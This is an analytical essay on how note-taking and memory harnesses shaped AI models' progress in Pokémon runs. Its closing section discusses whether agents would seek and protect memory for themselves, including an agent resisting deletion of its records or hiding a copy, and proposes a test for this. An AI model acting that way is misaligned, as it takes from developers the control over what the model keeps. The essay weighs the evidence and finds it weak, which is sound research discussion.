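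A model can also correct a mistake on the spot if it runs out of other ideas. In the Olivine Lighthouse in Pokémon Crystal, the way forward is to fall through a hole in the floor. Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the holes as dangerous. After trying everything that seemed safer, it stepped into one and soon cleared the tower. Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same harness, got caught in a loop of bad assumptions and spent 16,403 steps before it earned the Fog Badge, according to Karten and colleagues. A belief that something is dangerous is hard to correct because the model avoids the action that would test it.

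### Revising memory from the history of play

The history of play could have exposed both false beliefs about Mt. Moon, but Claude's harness removed that history from the prompt at every reset. In *Continual Harness*, Karten and colleagues instead had a model, called the Refiner, review the recent history and use it to revise the stored records. They tested the system on Pokémon Red and Emerald.

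The player begins with a general prompt, a text map of its surroundings and no stored knowledge about the game. After a warm-up period, the Refiner runs at a fixed interval of steps. It reads the raw record of the latest stretch of play and looks for signs of failure, including navigation loops, failed tool calls, goals without progress and missed chances to explore. It then makes four passes:

1. It rewrites the system prompt in light of the failures it found.
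2. It creates, edits or deletes sub-agents, the specialised helpers that the player can call.
3. It saves successful sequences as reusable skills and repairs code that crashed.
4. It adds missing facts to memory, updates stale entries and lowers the importance of entries about areas the player has left.

The player continues from the same point in the game, with the revised records in its next prompt. The Refiner's lessons from earlier failures also remain available in later passes.

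The fourth pass could correct an error like Kimi K3's. If the stretch of play that the Refiner reads still includes the record of the parcel's delivery, the Refiner can remove the errand as out of date. Claude's belief about Route 4 would be harder to correct. Claude's visit to the Pokémon Center before it entered the cave would disprove the belief, but the Refiner would have to look back far enough to find that visit and recognise its relevance. The belief had also been false from the start, rather than becoming outdated. The published procedure has no separate step for checking each old entry against the evidence for it.

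The Refiner uses the same model as the player. If the player mistakes a house for a Pokémon Center, the Refiner may look at the same screenshot and make the same mistake. The text map reduces this risk for walls and doors, but not for every misunderstanding of the game.

The paper's best evidence that errors were fixed concerns how efficiently the player found its way. It comes from skills, not memory, partly because errors in code are easier to notice. A bad route-finding program may crash or produce a route that is obviously too long, while a false sentence in memory produces no error message. The player also seldom opened its memory entries. It saw their titles at every step but had to request the full text, and most entries went unused. An unread false entry does little harm unless its title is misleading, but nobody is likely to correct it.

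Claude also failed to use some correct notes during its runs. In Mt. Moon, it kept trying to get through a barrier that its own notes described as impassable. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses this problem with a separate memory agent that watches another agent work. At regular intervals, the memory agent reads the recent history and updates a store that keeps facts apart from attempts and their results. It can delete outdated or wrong entries. It then decides whether to remind the other agent of something, such as a method that has already failed.

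Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on a set of command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on customer-service tasks when Claude Opus 4.6 served as its memory agent. Some of this gain could come from a stronger model reviewing Sonnet's work, but Opus 4.6 also improved by about 2.5 percentage points on each set of tasks when another instance of itself managed the memory. Well-chosen reminders worked better than showing the agent the whole store or reminding it every time. Wu and colleagues measured how many tasks were finished, but not how many false entries the memory agent removed or added, and none of the tasks lasted for weeks like a Pokémon run.

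In a follow-up from mid-2026, Karten and colleagues tried Continual Harness on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player isn't told. They ran the Refiner at regular intervals and after each completed level and each defeat. They also gave every memory entry a confidence score from 1 to 5, where 1 meant an untested guess, 2 weak evidence, 3 an unverified inference, 4 a rule confirmed once and 5 a rule confirmed repeatedly. They wanted to keep speculative rules available without letting them dominate later decisions.

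Such a score would have been useful for Claude's note about the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City, which deserved a 2 or 3 until Claude tried the door. If a model raised the score only after a new observation, the score would also keep it from becoming surer of a guess just by rereading it. On Route 4, however, Claude thought every blackout confirmed its belief, so it would probably have given that belief a 5. Karten and colleagues did not compare runs with and without the scores, so how much the scores helped is unknown.

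Karten and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that misleading evidence can still distort what the system learns over a long task. They want the Refiner to get better at auditing evidence and at deciding which parts of the history to turn into memory. For that, an entry would need to point to the observation behind it. One of Opus 4.6's notes already did this by recording a solid wall on floor B1F as confirmed at step 14,557. If the harness kept the full history, a Refiner could go back to that step and check whether Claude had tested the whole wall.

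## How much the notes contributed to progress

The direct way to measure how much notes helped is to run one model through the same part of a game several times with notes and several times without. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the Claude, Gemini or GPT streams. The closest experiments suggest that written notes helped capable models a little, stored code helped more, and differences between models mattered more than either.

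### Tests that added only notes

The cleanest comparison of a model with and without notes comes from outside Pokémon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches, rose from 60.4% to 67.2% when Anthropic gave it a folder for notes, so it failed about a sixth less often.

A searching agent needs notes for much the same reason as a Pokémon player. Both find facts early and use them after the history containing them is gone. But a Pokémon game also records progress. It stores the player's badges, items, team and position, and it keeps some roads closed until the player has finished an earlier errand. A model that forgets everything can read some of its past from the screen, which a searching agent can't do. Notes could therefore help less in Pokémon than in search, or they could help more because a full playthrough lasts much longer.

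The gain also depends on the model. Anthropic reports that in Slay the Spire, files helped Fable 5 three times as much as they helped Opus 4.8, so we can't infer much about one model's gain from another's.

The closest thing to a test of notes alone in Pokémon is a comparison in *Research Notes*, from spring 2025. The developer let Claude 3.7 Sonnet play without a map label tool, then added the tool and saw "immediate but marginal benefits". Without the tool, for example, Claude saw the Pokémon Center, got lost trying to walk through its door, and forgot where the building was. It no longer forgot the location once it had labels.

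Claude did not use the tool well on its own. The developer had to tell it firmly in the prompt to label every door and staircase after going through it, because otherwise Claude did not treat them as important. So some of the benefit came from a person deciding what was worth recording. The developer also let the models draw their own maps out of text characters, which did more harm than good. The maps had inconsistent coordinates and pointed the wrong way, even when the developer supplied accurate data on walls in place of the screenshot.

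The developer came to think that forgetting was a less serious problem than poor vision and poor navigation. Remembering where a building is does not get Claude inside if it cannot tell the building from open ground. A conversation history, an occasional summary and a few extra notes dealt with most of the forgetting.

However, this test probably underestimates labels. The developer judged them by watching and did not count steps with and without them. The runs were also short. A run of 2,000 steps cost about $30 and typically took a model only as far as the second town or partway through Viridian Forest. Labels are most useful when a model returns to a place long after losing the history of its first visit, which seldom happens in the opening hours. The developer didn't want to pay an estimated $1,500 to get through Mt. Moon, where labels would have had more chance to help.

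### Minimal, self-refining and expert harnesses

The best measurements on Pokémon games come from the *Continual Harness* experiments. Karten and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite on Red and Emerald, running each combination of model and harness at least three times. They measured progress up to the third gym, using 18 milestones for Red and 31 for Emerald.

They compared three kinds of harness:

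- The minimal harness supplied a screenshot, a text map of the area on screen, the buttons and a general prompt.
- The self-refining harness supplied the same things and added the Refiner, which revised the prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory during play.
- The expert harness included specialist sub-agents, a route-finding program, a damage calculator and a list of objectives, all prepared by people.

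Some self-refining runs started from scratch. Others, called bootstrap runs, started with the records from an earlier successful run. The Refiner kept revising these records in some bootstrap runs and left them frozen in the rest. The table shows how far the models got on Emerald in 24 hours and what each run cost in API fees.

| Model | Harness | Milestones reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | minimal | 98% | $215 |
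| Pro | self-refining, from scratch | 100% | $130 |
| Pro | self-refining, both bootstrap versions | 96–100% | $110–140 |
| Flash | minimal | 77% | $30 |
| Flash | self-refining, bootstrap with further revision | 80% | $42 |
| Flash-Lite | minimal | 20% | $11 |
| Flash-Lite | self-refining, all versions | 3–13% | similar or higher |

The self-refining harness cut Pro's cost by about 40% and changed its progress by only two percentage points, which is less than one of the 31 milestones. Flash reached about one more milestone for an extra $12, and its other self-refining runs varied widely. Flash-Lite reached about six milestones with the minimal harness but only one to four when it kept its own records.

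Progress differed much more between models than between harnesses. In the minimal harness, Pro reached almost five times as many milestones as Flash-Lite, and no change of harness came close to making up that difference.

The researchers used button presses instead of cost for the comparison with the expert harness. They report that the self-refining harness closed most of the gap between the minimal and expert harnesses in both games, but they give no percentage. The remaining gap was widest in long battles and inside gyms, where a player has to talk to people and solve puzzles.

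### Which of the stored records helped

The self-refining harness added memory and three other things to the minimal harness. Karten and colleagues did not test a version with everything except memory, so the table does not isolate memory's contribution. They attribute most of the difference to skills, which are saved routines the model can call again.

The evidence comes from comparing the navigation routes that the model's skills produced with the shortest possible routes, which a standard algorithm can calculate. At the start of a run from scratch, the skills' routes were nearly 50% longer than the best ones. The Refiner repaired the skills as they failed, and the excess soon fell below 10% and stayed there. These figures cover only the best tenth of the navigation skills, so they overstate how well the skills worked overall. But the model did call such skills hundreds of times in 24 hours,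 whereas in the minimal harness it never called one.

Most of Pro's $85 saving plausibly came from shorter routes, which need fewer button presses, and from skills, which can press many buttons without the model having to reason about each one. Skills are stored outside the context window, so some of the credit belongs to external storage, but mainly to code that did the same thing every time rather than to notes that the model had to find, read and interpret.

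The researchers also tracked how often the model opened its memory entries in two places where it tended to get stuck, Mauville Gym in Emerald and Mt. Moon in Red. In runs from scratch, it wrote many entries but rarely reopened them. In bootstrap runs, it opened the inherited entries much more often.

The bootstrap runs on Emerald provide a rough check on the value of memory, because they had a complete set of notes from a successful run and used them where the game was hard. Very valuable notes should have made these runs go clearly better than the runs from scratch, but for Pro the two went about equally well, at a similar cost. The bootstrap runs had also inherited skills and sub-agents, which makes the lack of a clear advantage more surprising. Written notes probably contributed little over this part of the game.

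The results on Red are hard to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. Its main text reports that bootstrap runs with further revision were more efficient than runs from scratch at every milestone. An appendix describes the same kind of run falling behind from about step 213 and ending up worse than the minimal harness. The appendix attributes this to new, untested sub-agents that replaced the inherited ones. Only about 6% of sub-agent calls in these runs went to inherited ones, whereas every memory entry the model opened was inherited. If the appendix is right, the good notes these runs inherited did not make up for their poor new sub-agents.

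### Why the minimal harness almost finished

Pro reached 98% of the milestones in a harness that the paper describes as having no memory, although the harness did store some state. In the code that Karten and colleagues published, the minimal harness is an option called "simple", which keeps a general set of tools and lets the model rewrite its list of objectives. A smaller option removes the objectives, but the paper's comparison did not use it. The software also keeps a short-term window of recent conversation. The paper does not give the window's length, which matters because a long one could hold everything the model had done in the past hour.

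Pro probably had access to its recent actions and its next goal, but it lacked lasting notes about places, people and puzzles.

Pro may not have needed its notes much, because the test covered a short and fairly linear part of the game. The best human speedrunners complete all 31 milestones in about an hour. The game blocks many wrong turns, the text map showed where Pro could walk, and Pro had probably learned the order of the towns in training. By contrast, during its 50,000 steps in Silph Co., Opus 4.5 had to keep track of which of the eleven floors it had searched, and it couldn't find that information in the game or a guide.

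The Emerald result is therefore good evidence that a strong model can get through the early game without lasting notes, but only weak evidence that it can do the same in the later dungeons, where the streamed runs spent most of their time.

Flash-Lite's result shows that keeping records can also make a model worse. Flash-Lite had to diagnose its own failures and write its own instructions. A bad edit to the system prompt affects every later step, and a model that misunderstands its situation will also write misleading memory entries. Maintaining the records also took tokens and time. Karten and colleagues conclude that a model must be capable enough to use the components properly, but they did not measure which of these problems made Flash-Lite worse. The rewritten prompt may have been mostly responsible, rather than the memory entries.

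### Different models in the same harness

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models in the same harness, up to the first gym in Emerald, to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, while an average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in every run, but its times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. The slowest run took more than three times as long as the fastest with the same model, harness and game. A twofold or threefold difference between two streamed runs could therefore easily be luck.

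The same researchers found that no model made real progress in Emerald without a sophisticated harness. Two months later, the *Continual Harness* paper reported that Pro almost finished a longer part of the game with a minimal harness. The text map and a better model may explain much of the difference. Lasting notes cannot explain it, since the minimal harness had none.

Zhang's Crystal race was a simpler comparison of the same kind, in which both models had the same notepad, map and tools. Karten and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in about half as many steps and with about 60% fewer tokens.

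The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew later in the game. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that Gemini 3 Pro used 1.88 billion tokens in its 17-day run, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed an estimated 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens. This estimate depends heavily on one bad stretch before the Fog Badge, where Gemini 2.5 Pro took 16,403 steps, two-thirds as many as Gemini 3 Pro took for the whole game.

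Both models had the same notepad, so access to one cannot explain the result. Gemini 3 Pro may have written better notes, read them more carefully, or reasoned better about its current situation. It showed good judgement when it decided to step into a hole in the Olivine Lighthouse, and nothing in the published account suggests that a note helped.

### Successive Claude models

Hershey's harness changed less than Zhang's, so the Claude runs are a fair guide to how the models improved. They also include the clearest change in how a model used its notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seldom seemed to read its notes, but viewers found that Opus 4.5 referred back to recent events, avoided obstacles it had already met, and followed its own written directions to places it had visited. It could usually repeat something it had done if it had written down how.

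Some of this improvement came from Opus 4.5 making better use of the history still in its context window, rather than from its notes. It could seem to remember what had happened for about 15 minutes of play, but after that it depended on what it had written down.

In the same run, Opus 4.5's notes helped more in the Safari Zone than in the Cinnabar Mansion. The model got through the Safari Zone, which viewers had expected to be a major obstacle, in about 8,000 steps. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* credits its improved note-taking and a fairly disciplined search of the whole area. In the Cinnabar Mansion, the same model with the same notes needed 112,000 steps. It kept misjudging which switches open which barriers and recording its wrong conclusions.

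The park and the mansion are not equally difficult, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the notes helped, but the comparison is consistent with the rest of the run. Searching the park requires a list of where the player has been, which Opus 4.5 could keep accurately. Getting through the mansion requires a correct understanding of cause and effect, which Opus 4.5 never had and better note-keeping could not have supplied.

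Opus 4.6 then reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps. Opus 4.5 had spent about 162,000 of its 230,000 steps in two buildings, Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion, so most of the improvement came from not getting stuck there. Opus 4.6 may have kept better notes about the floors and switches, or it may have picked up the Card Key because, unlike Opus 4.5, it did not treat items on the ground as worthless. Viewers did not follow the Opus 4.6 run closely enough to tell.

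Anthropic published the files that Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4.6 had each written after about 14,000 steps. Opus 4.6 had better notes and more badges, but it is unclear which caused which. A model still in the second town has had few gyms, mazes or defeats to learn from, so its notes will be full of trivia partly because it has made so little progress.

According to the history, Opus 4.7 won mainly because it had better vision. Opus 4.6 had solved the first boulder puzzle in Victory Road by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, a method that became less practical with each later puzzle. Opus 4.7 could see the switches. Once it had found a solution, its notes let it repeat that solution.

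Even in this comparison, the harness changed. For example, Opus 4.7 could press the A button several times in one step in menus and conversations. One viewer thought this mattered more than the new zoom tool, because running from random battles took fewer steps and so filled less of the context window. Another suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far.

### Gemini's two Blue runs

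Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue much faster the second time. Its summaries, goals and maps were better, but almost everything else had changed too, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the speedup.

The second run had a finished harness, a newer version of the model and an instruction to play as a newcomer. It did not benefit from the first run's records because it started without them.

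Gemini's second run took 65% fewer steps than its first but only halved the hours, because its steps averaged about 40 seconds, up from about 27. Sonnet 4.5's times varied so much in an unchanged harness that luck could account for a good part of the difference between Gemini's runs.

The automatic map that Zhang had considered necessary in 2025 was not essential to a newer Gemini model, at least one that could write code. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Gemini finished Blue again around March 2026 in a much weaker harness, without the map, the ready-made pathfinder, the boulder agent or data on which tiles it could walk on. It could still write Python scripts to plan its routes.

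### What the models already knew

A note can also get credit for something the model knew before the run began. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes Gemini's early lead over Claude to knowing from training that the way out of Cerulean City is past a tree on the east side, which the player has to cut down. Later Claude models also knew this. If Gemini wrote the tree into its goals, the goal would look like a discovery, but Gemini could probably have recalled the tree without the note.

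The independent developer who replicated Anthropic's FireRed run did two tests of how much notes contributed to Claude Fable 5's progress. Each test was a single run by a hobbyist, so the numbers are rough.

*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* reports that Fable 5 earned its first badge after 1,785 steps, at a cost of $65.40. It also describes signs that Fable 5 had memorised knowledge of the game. Fable 5 wrote a note about Oak's Parcel 141 steps before it received the item. The developer used a Chinese translation of the game, but Fable 5 referred to Viridian and Pewter by the towns' English names. On Route 3, it recognised a minor opponent from his opening line and tried to recall which Pokémon he had.

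Notes from a long Pokémon run contain both what the model observed and what it recalled, even when it is prompted to ignore its memories.

The note about the parcel was correct but may have contributed almost nothing, because Fable 5 had already recalled the errand from memory once and could presumably have done so again after any reset. It could not have recalled whether it had already delivered the parcel, how strong its team was, or where it had found a gap in a ledge. In a familiar game, the most valuable notes are therefore records of what has happened in the current run, since the model can largely recall the plot without notes.

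For comparison, the developer ran Fable 5 on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal with the same harness. Over 763 steps, the game restarted from the beginning three times, but the notes carried over. Fable 5 worked out that the player can jump down ledges but not climb them, and it recorded each gap it tried, but it never crossed Route 29, the first road in the game. In FireRed, it had crossed the first road in both directions and delivered the parcel by step 278.

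The developer attributes the difference to Fable 5 remembering FireRed in detail but Crystal only in outline. The two roads also have different layouts, and the Crystal run ended early because the API credit ran out. Still, accurate notes and a sensible method were not enough to get Fable 5 across one road in 763 steps.

### A game without guides

About a month after the FireRed run, the developer tried a game that Fable 5 was very unlikely to have read about. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze describes a run on Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game released in January 2026 in which the player joins the criminals. It used the same model, harness and 2,000-step limit as the FireRed run.

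| Over 2,000 steps | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | first badge, on to Route 3 | middle of the first mission |
| Equivalent playing time for a person | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Tokens written | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |
| Summaries | 100 | 99 |
| Times Fable 5 wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |

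Fable 5 got about a third as far and wrote 80% more text on the way. It updated its notes almost equally often in both games, which qingze takes as a sign that memory was not what held it back. In qingze's view, its main weakness was turning what it saw on the screen into a map.

How often Fable 5 updated its notes doesn't show whether it wrote down what it would need. At step 456, it stood in front of what it called a "PokeCenter-like building" but walked on without recording the position, because it was looking for a warehouse. At step 1,570, it received a quest to visit a chef in the Pokémon Center, recorded this in its notes, and went back to its base. Near the end, at step 1,968, it was still guessing in its notes at how to reach the town and the Center. One line giving the building's position at step 456 could have prevented much of this wandering, though the omission mattered more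 because Fable 5 navigated poorly.

Other notes seemed to help. After Fable 5 lost to another recruit, it wrote down a plan for the rematch, trained its team and won. It also noted that the player can cross light blue water but not dark blue water, and it kept a list of dead ends. It could not have recalled any of this from a guide in this game. But without a run in which the developer took the page of notes away, it is impossible to know how much further the notes got Fable 5.

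The comparison between the two games has another weakness, which qingze acknowledges. The warehouse at the start of the fan-made game is a much harder maze than anything at the start of FireRed, so Fable 5 might have been slower there even with a guide. The threefold gap therefore reflects both the value of memorised knowledge and the difficulty of the maze.

Karten and colleagues avoided memorised guides in a different way, by testing the self-refining harness on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. They report that it scored 20.54% at a cost of $774. Like the Pokémon results, that score combines the effects of the prompt, memory, skills and sub-agents.

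For the next test, qingze proposed changing FireRed's geography while keeping its look and its rules. Fable 5's memories of the map would then mislead it instead of helping. Several runs of that version with the page of notes and several without it would also measure how much the notes contribute when the model can no longer rely on a guide.

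## What stored notes do to an agent's horizon

An agent's "horizon" can mean how long it operates, how long a task it can finish, or how far ahead it weighs consequences. An agent can have a long horizon in one of these senses and a short one in another, even within a single run. The Pokémon runs lasted far longer than any context window, but Claude Opus 4.5 played for months without finishing the game and walked past an item that it would need for the last dungeon. Its notes helped it most with continuing to operate and least with looking ahead.

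### How long an agent operates

A language model needs notes to connect what it does now with what it learned days ago. It can keep playing without them, because a harness can keep it pressing buttons for as long as the run is funded. Even finishing a game doesn't require a plan that lasts from start to end. Engadget reports that 1.16 million people typed button presses into the chat box of Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 stream that partly inspired Hershey's project. They finished Red in a little over 16 days with nobody in charge, but unlike a model without notes, they could remember the previous day's play.

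Summaries alone make a weak connection because the model keeps rewriting them. Gemini's first Blue run took 106,505 steps, which comes to about 1,065 summaries at one per 100 steps. Suppose each summary replaced the one before, and a fact had a 99.9% chance of getting through each rewriting, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through all of them would be

0.999^1065 ≈ 0.34

At an error rate of one in a thousand, an agent would lose about two-thirds of the facts from the first day. Storing facts separately and never rewriting them avoids this loss.

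Gemini's actual harness was kinder than this, because it compressed the old summaries only about 106 times in that run. The result depends heavily on both the number of rewritings and the chance of surviving each one:

| Chance of surviving one rewriting | Survives 106 rewritings | Survives 1,065 rewritings |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 34% | 0.002% |

In practice, the losses are not independent. A model will almost certainly copy its current goal into the next summary because it is working toward that goal, but it is much more likely to drop a detail that has not come up for a week.

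Real summaries can lose far more than the table assumes. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put 20 unusual project rules, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, into a simulated conversation of 88 turns and had it summarised repeatedly. On average, 91% of the rules survived one round, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. The summaries were severe, shrinking the text 31-fold by the third round, and Zahn and Chana are promoting their own storage system. But even a much gentler process would be unlikely to preserve a fact through 106 rounds.

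After Zahn and Chana summarised 2,000 facts about drugs, the model answered 40% of questions about them correctly and reported that it lacked the information for the rest. But when it lost a project rule, it carried on confidently and broke the rule. A direct question can reveal a gap in a summary, but nothing prompts a model to look for a rule it has lost while it is working.

Some details survive in a changed form. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "summarization drift" for the way repeated compression leaves an agent with a generic version of its past that fails in unusual cases. A summary might shorten "the gold teeth are still on the ground in the Safari Zone" to "explored the Safari Zone", which is true but useless to a player looking for the teeth.

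A separate store is safe from this only if the model leaves the old entries alone. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Dylan Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when a model kept revising them. GPT-5.4 received the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could already solve without any memory, and wrote down general lessons that it updated after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

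Both versions used correct solutions, so the repeated updating must have caused the harm. Zhang and colleagues found that the model sometimes grouped unrelated puzzles together, or kept a lesson but dropped the conditions under which it applied. In several other tests, keeping the raw records of past attempts worked about as well as the lessons. Newer models had a similar problem when they managed their own memory files. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 58%, then fell to 48% by step 400. DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up worse than it had been without memory.

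Some of the Pokémon harnesses work more like a summary, and others more like a store of unedited notes. Claude could change one file and leave the others as they were. In the FireRed replication, Fable 5 had to rewrite its whole page of notes at every update, which it did 68 times in 2,000 steps. If each line had a 99% chance of surviving a rewrite, a line from the first page would have about a 50% chance of still being on the last.

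### How long a task it can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work on its own.

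*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at about five hours for software tasks, yet the model played Pokémon for months. These figures are compatible because a time horizon is based on how long a task takes people, and an agent can spend months on a game that a child finishes in a few weeks of evenings, or fail to finish it at all.

It is less clear whether a Pokémon game is one long task or many short ones. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

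People could not split a Pokémon game up and play the parts in parallel, because the eighth gym stays shut until the player has seven badges. But a new player could take over after almost any badge with the saved game and half a page of notes. A player who took over halfway through the Cinnabar Mansion would need an accurate account of what every switch does.

After a context reset, the model starts again with only its notes and the current state of the game. It can finish longer tasks if those notes contain what it will need after the reset. Opus 4.5 wrote such notes in the Safari Zone, but in the Pokémon Mansion its notes passed on its misunderstandings of the switches.

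Better models finish longer tasks, but they do not always get further in the game, because a single obstacle they cannot get past can stop a run. Cotra reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5, though the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In Pokémon, Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about an eighth of the steps Opus 4.5 took, then got stuck in the same cave.

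Agents doing real work also succeed less often as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also varied by type of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% for those that involved writing code for serving models. Monitoring a training run doesn't get much harder over several days, because most checks depend little on earlier ones.

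METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

Deciding what to write down also takes judgment. When the player writes a note, no program can check whether it will matter, and the player may not find out for weeks. This makes note-taking harder to train than coding, where a test can show within seconds whether a program works.

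### The gold teeth

The clearest case of a model keeping a goal without looking ahead is Opus 4.5's first visit to the Safari Zone. Opus 4.5 got Surf, which lets the player cross water, but left the gold teeth nearby even though it knew the warden would trade them for Strength.

Claude spent months in the Cinnabar Mansion before it realised that it needed Strength and went back for the Gold Teeth. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* calls the return trip a triumph of memory management.

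That praise is fair, because Claude was still trying to finish the game after hundreds of resets and could use directions it had written months before. Earlier models might never have recovered from the mistake. But the notes helped only once Claude knew what it was looking for. To avoid the mistake on the first visit, it would have had to connect an item a few tiles away with a cave it would not reach for months, and its notes didn't link the two.

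Perfect storage would not have solved this. Zahn and Chana propose a system that stores each fact separately, with its source, and retrieves it by an exact key. In their tests it found individual facts without error, even with 10,000 stored, though it answered only 78.9% of questions that required combining several facts. A Pokémon player with such a store could look up what the warden wants and get the right answer every time, but it would still have to think to do so while it was in the park.

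Poor foresight may not fully explain why Opus 4.5 left the teeth behind in the Safari Zone. It had an unusual habit of treating items on the ground as worthless, which had already delayed it by weeks in Silph Co. The teeth lie on the ground, whereas a character hands the player Surf, so it may have left the teeth out of habit, without considering whether it would need them later. Either way, its later need for the teeth did not change what it did at the time.

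The mistake also lost Claude only the time it took to go back, because the game leaves the teeth where they are until the player picks them up. An agent that deletes a file or misses a deadline may be unable to correct the mistake, however good its notes are.

The models planned ahead better after a failure. Gemini trained its team for more than 24 hours after losing to Misty. Opus 4.7 lost a close fight against the Champion, then bought healing items and revives for the next attempt, according to a viewer quoted in *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*. It also remembered to use a revive on its Ivysaur in the final battle. Notes can help with this kind of planning because a record of a defeat survives the next reset and gives the model a reason to prepare. They help much less with problems the model has not met yet.

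### How far the comparison with amnesia goes

The models are much like a person who cannot form new memories. Such a person cannot remember why they wrote a note or what they meant by it, so a wrong note can mislead them for a long time.

The comparison works less well for what happens between resets. A patient loses track of events continually, while a model keeps an exact record of everything in its context window. In Zahn and Chana's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could look up any of 7,000 facts without error when its window was almost full. A reset then removes everything except the summary and the stored notes. A model can prepare for this loss in a way that a patient cannot, because it can write the summary while it still has the full record. Drawing on a long history to choose a move is harder than looking up separate facts, though, and Gemini was much worse at it.

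Patients with amnesia can also learn without remembering. Henry Molaison, the best-known patient, got better over several days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he did not remember practising. The models on the streams could not improve like this, because nothing in the game changed them. Opus 4.5 was no better at seeing a spin tile after thousands of steps among them. The closest equivalent to a practised skill was Gemini's saved code, which worked the same way every time without Gemini having to recall how it wrote the code.

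Finally, comparing a model to an amnesia patient with a notebook makes it seem like a single mind trying to maintain its continuity, and hides the fact that developers partly decide what the model carries over from one day to the next. They can copy its notes, edit them, or give them to another model. Karten and colleagues started new runs with the records of an earlier one, and Joel Zhang wiped Gemini's records before its second Blue run.

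### Whether agents would seek memory for themselves

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means. By this argument, memory is one of those means. An agent that is trying to win a game, cure a disease or make money will do better if it knows what it has already tried, and the same is true of almost any goal that takes time. A capable agent will therefore tend to notice that memory is useful, acquire it and protect it.

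If the argument is right, a developer could end up with an agent that resists having its records deleted, even though nobody gave it that aim. The Pokémon runs may look like early evidence, since the models wrote notes for months and relied on them.

The notes are weak evidence that models extend their horizons on their own, because the developers gave them the goal of finishing the game, built the storage and told them to use it. Digi.no's *Nå blir KI-modeller satt på harde prøver*, a Norwegian article that draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes the development of a memory system that lets Claude keep track of what it learns during the game. A model that writes notes in this setup may just be following instructions.

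The models also managed their notes poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seldom seemed to read its notes, and Claude models deleted useful ones during cleanups. An agent with a strong drive to preserve its memory would presumably have taken better care of it. Newer models use their notes better, which fits the argument if it applies only to capable agents. But developers now want models that can work for long periods, which gives them a strong reason to train for good note-taking, so the improvement would probably have occurred without any such drive.

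Gemini's tools are somewhat closer to what the argument predicts. Karten and colleagues write that it built pathfinders, battle strategists and reusable scripts "without being asked to", so it decided on its own to make things for later use. But it had a set of tools designed for this purpose, and it readily deleted its own creations when it thought it had something better, treating them as means of winning the game.

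The memory experiments by Zhang and colleagues offer another hint. Models that could keep a raw record, delete it or condense it into a lesson usually kept it. Keeping it turned out to be the better choice, and these models were about twice as accurate as models that had to condense everything. But they may have kept records only because doing so took the least thought, and the researchers had again provided the memory store.

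Gemini may also have used a Pokémon's nickname as a note. It named its Bellsprout CHOPPY before teaching it Cut. The game saves the name, so it survives every reset and hints at what the Pokémon is for. But many human players choose names like this, and Gemini could have picked up the habit from them without intending the name as a reminder.

A better test would leave out the instructions. A developer could give a model a long task and a folder it can write to, without mentioning the folder, and see whether the model starts keeping records there. The developer could then make keeping the records slow the task down, or announce that they will be deleted, and see whether the model gives up some progress to save them. None of the streams included such a test. When Hershey and Joel Zhang reset their runs, the models had no way to object or to hide a copy.

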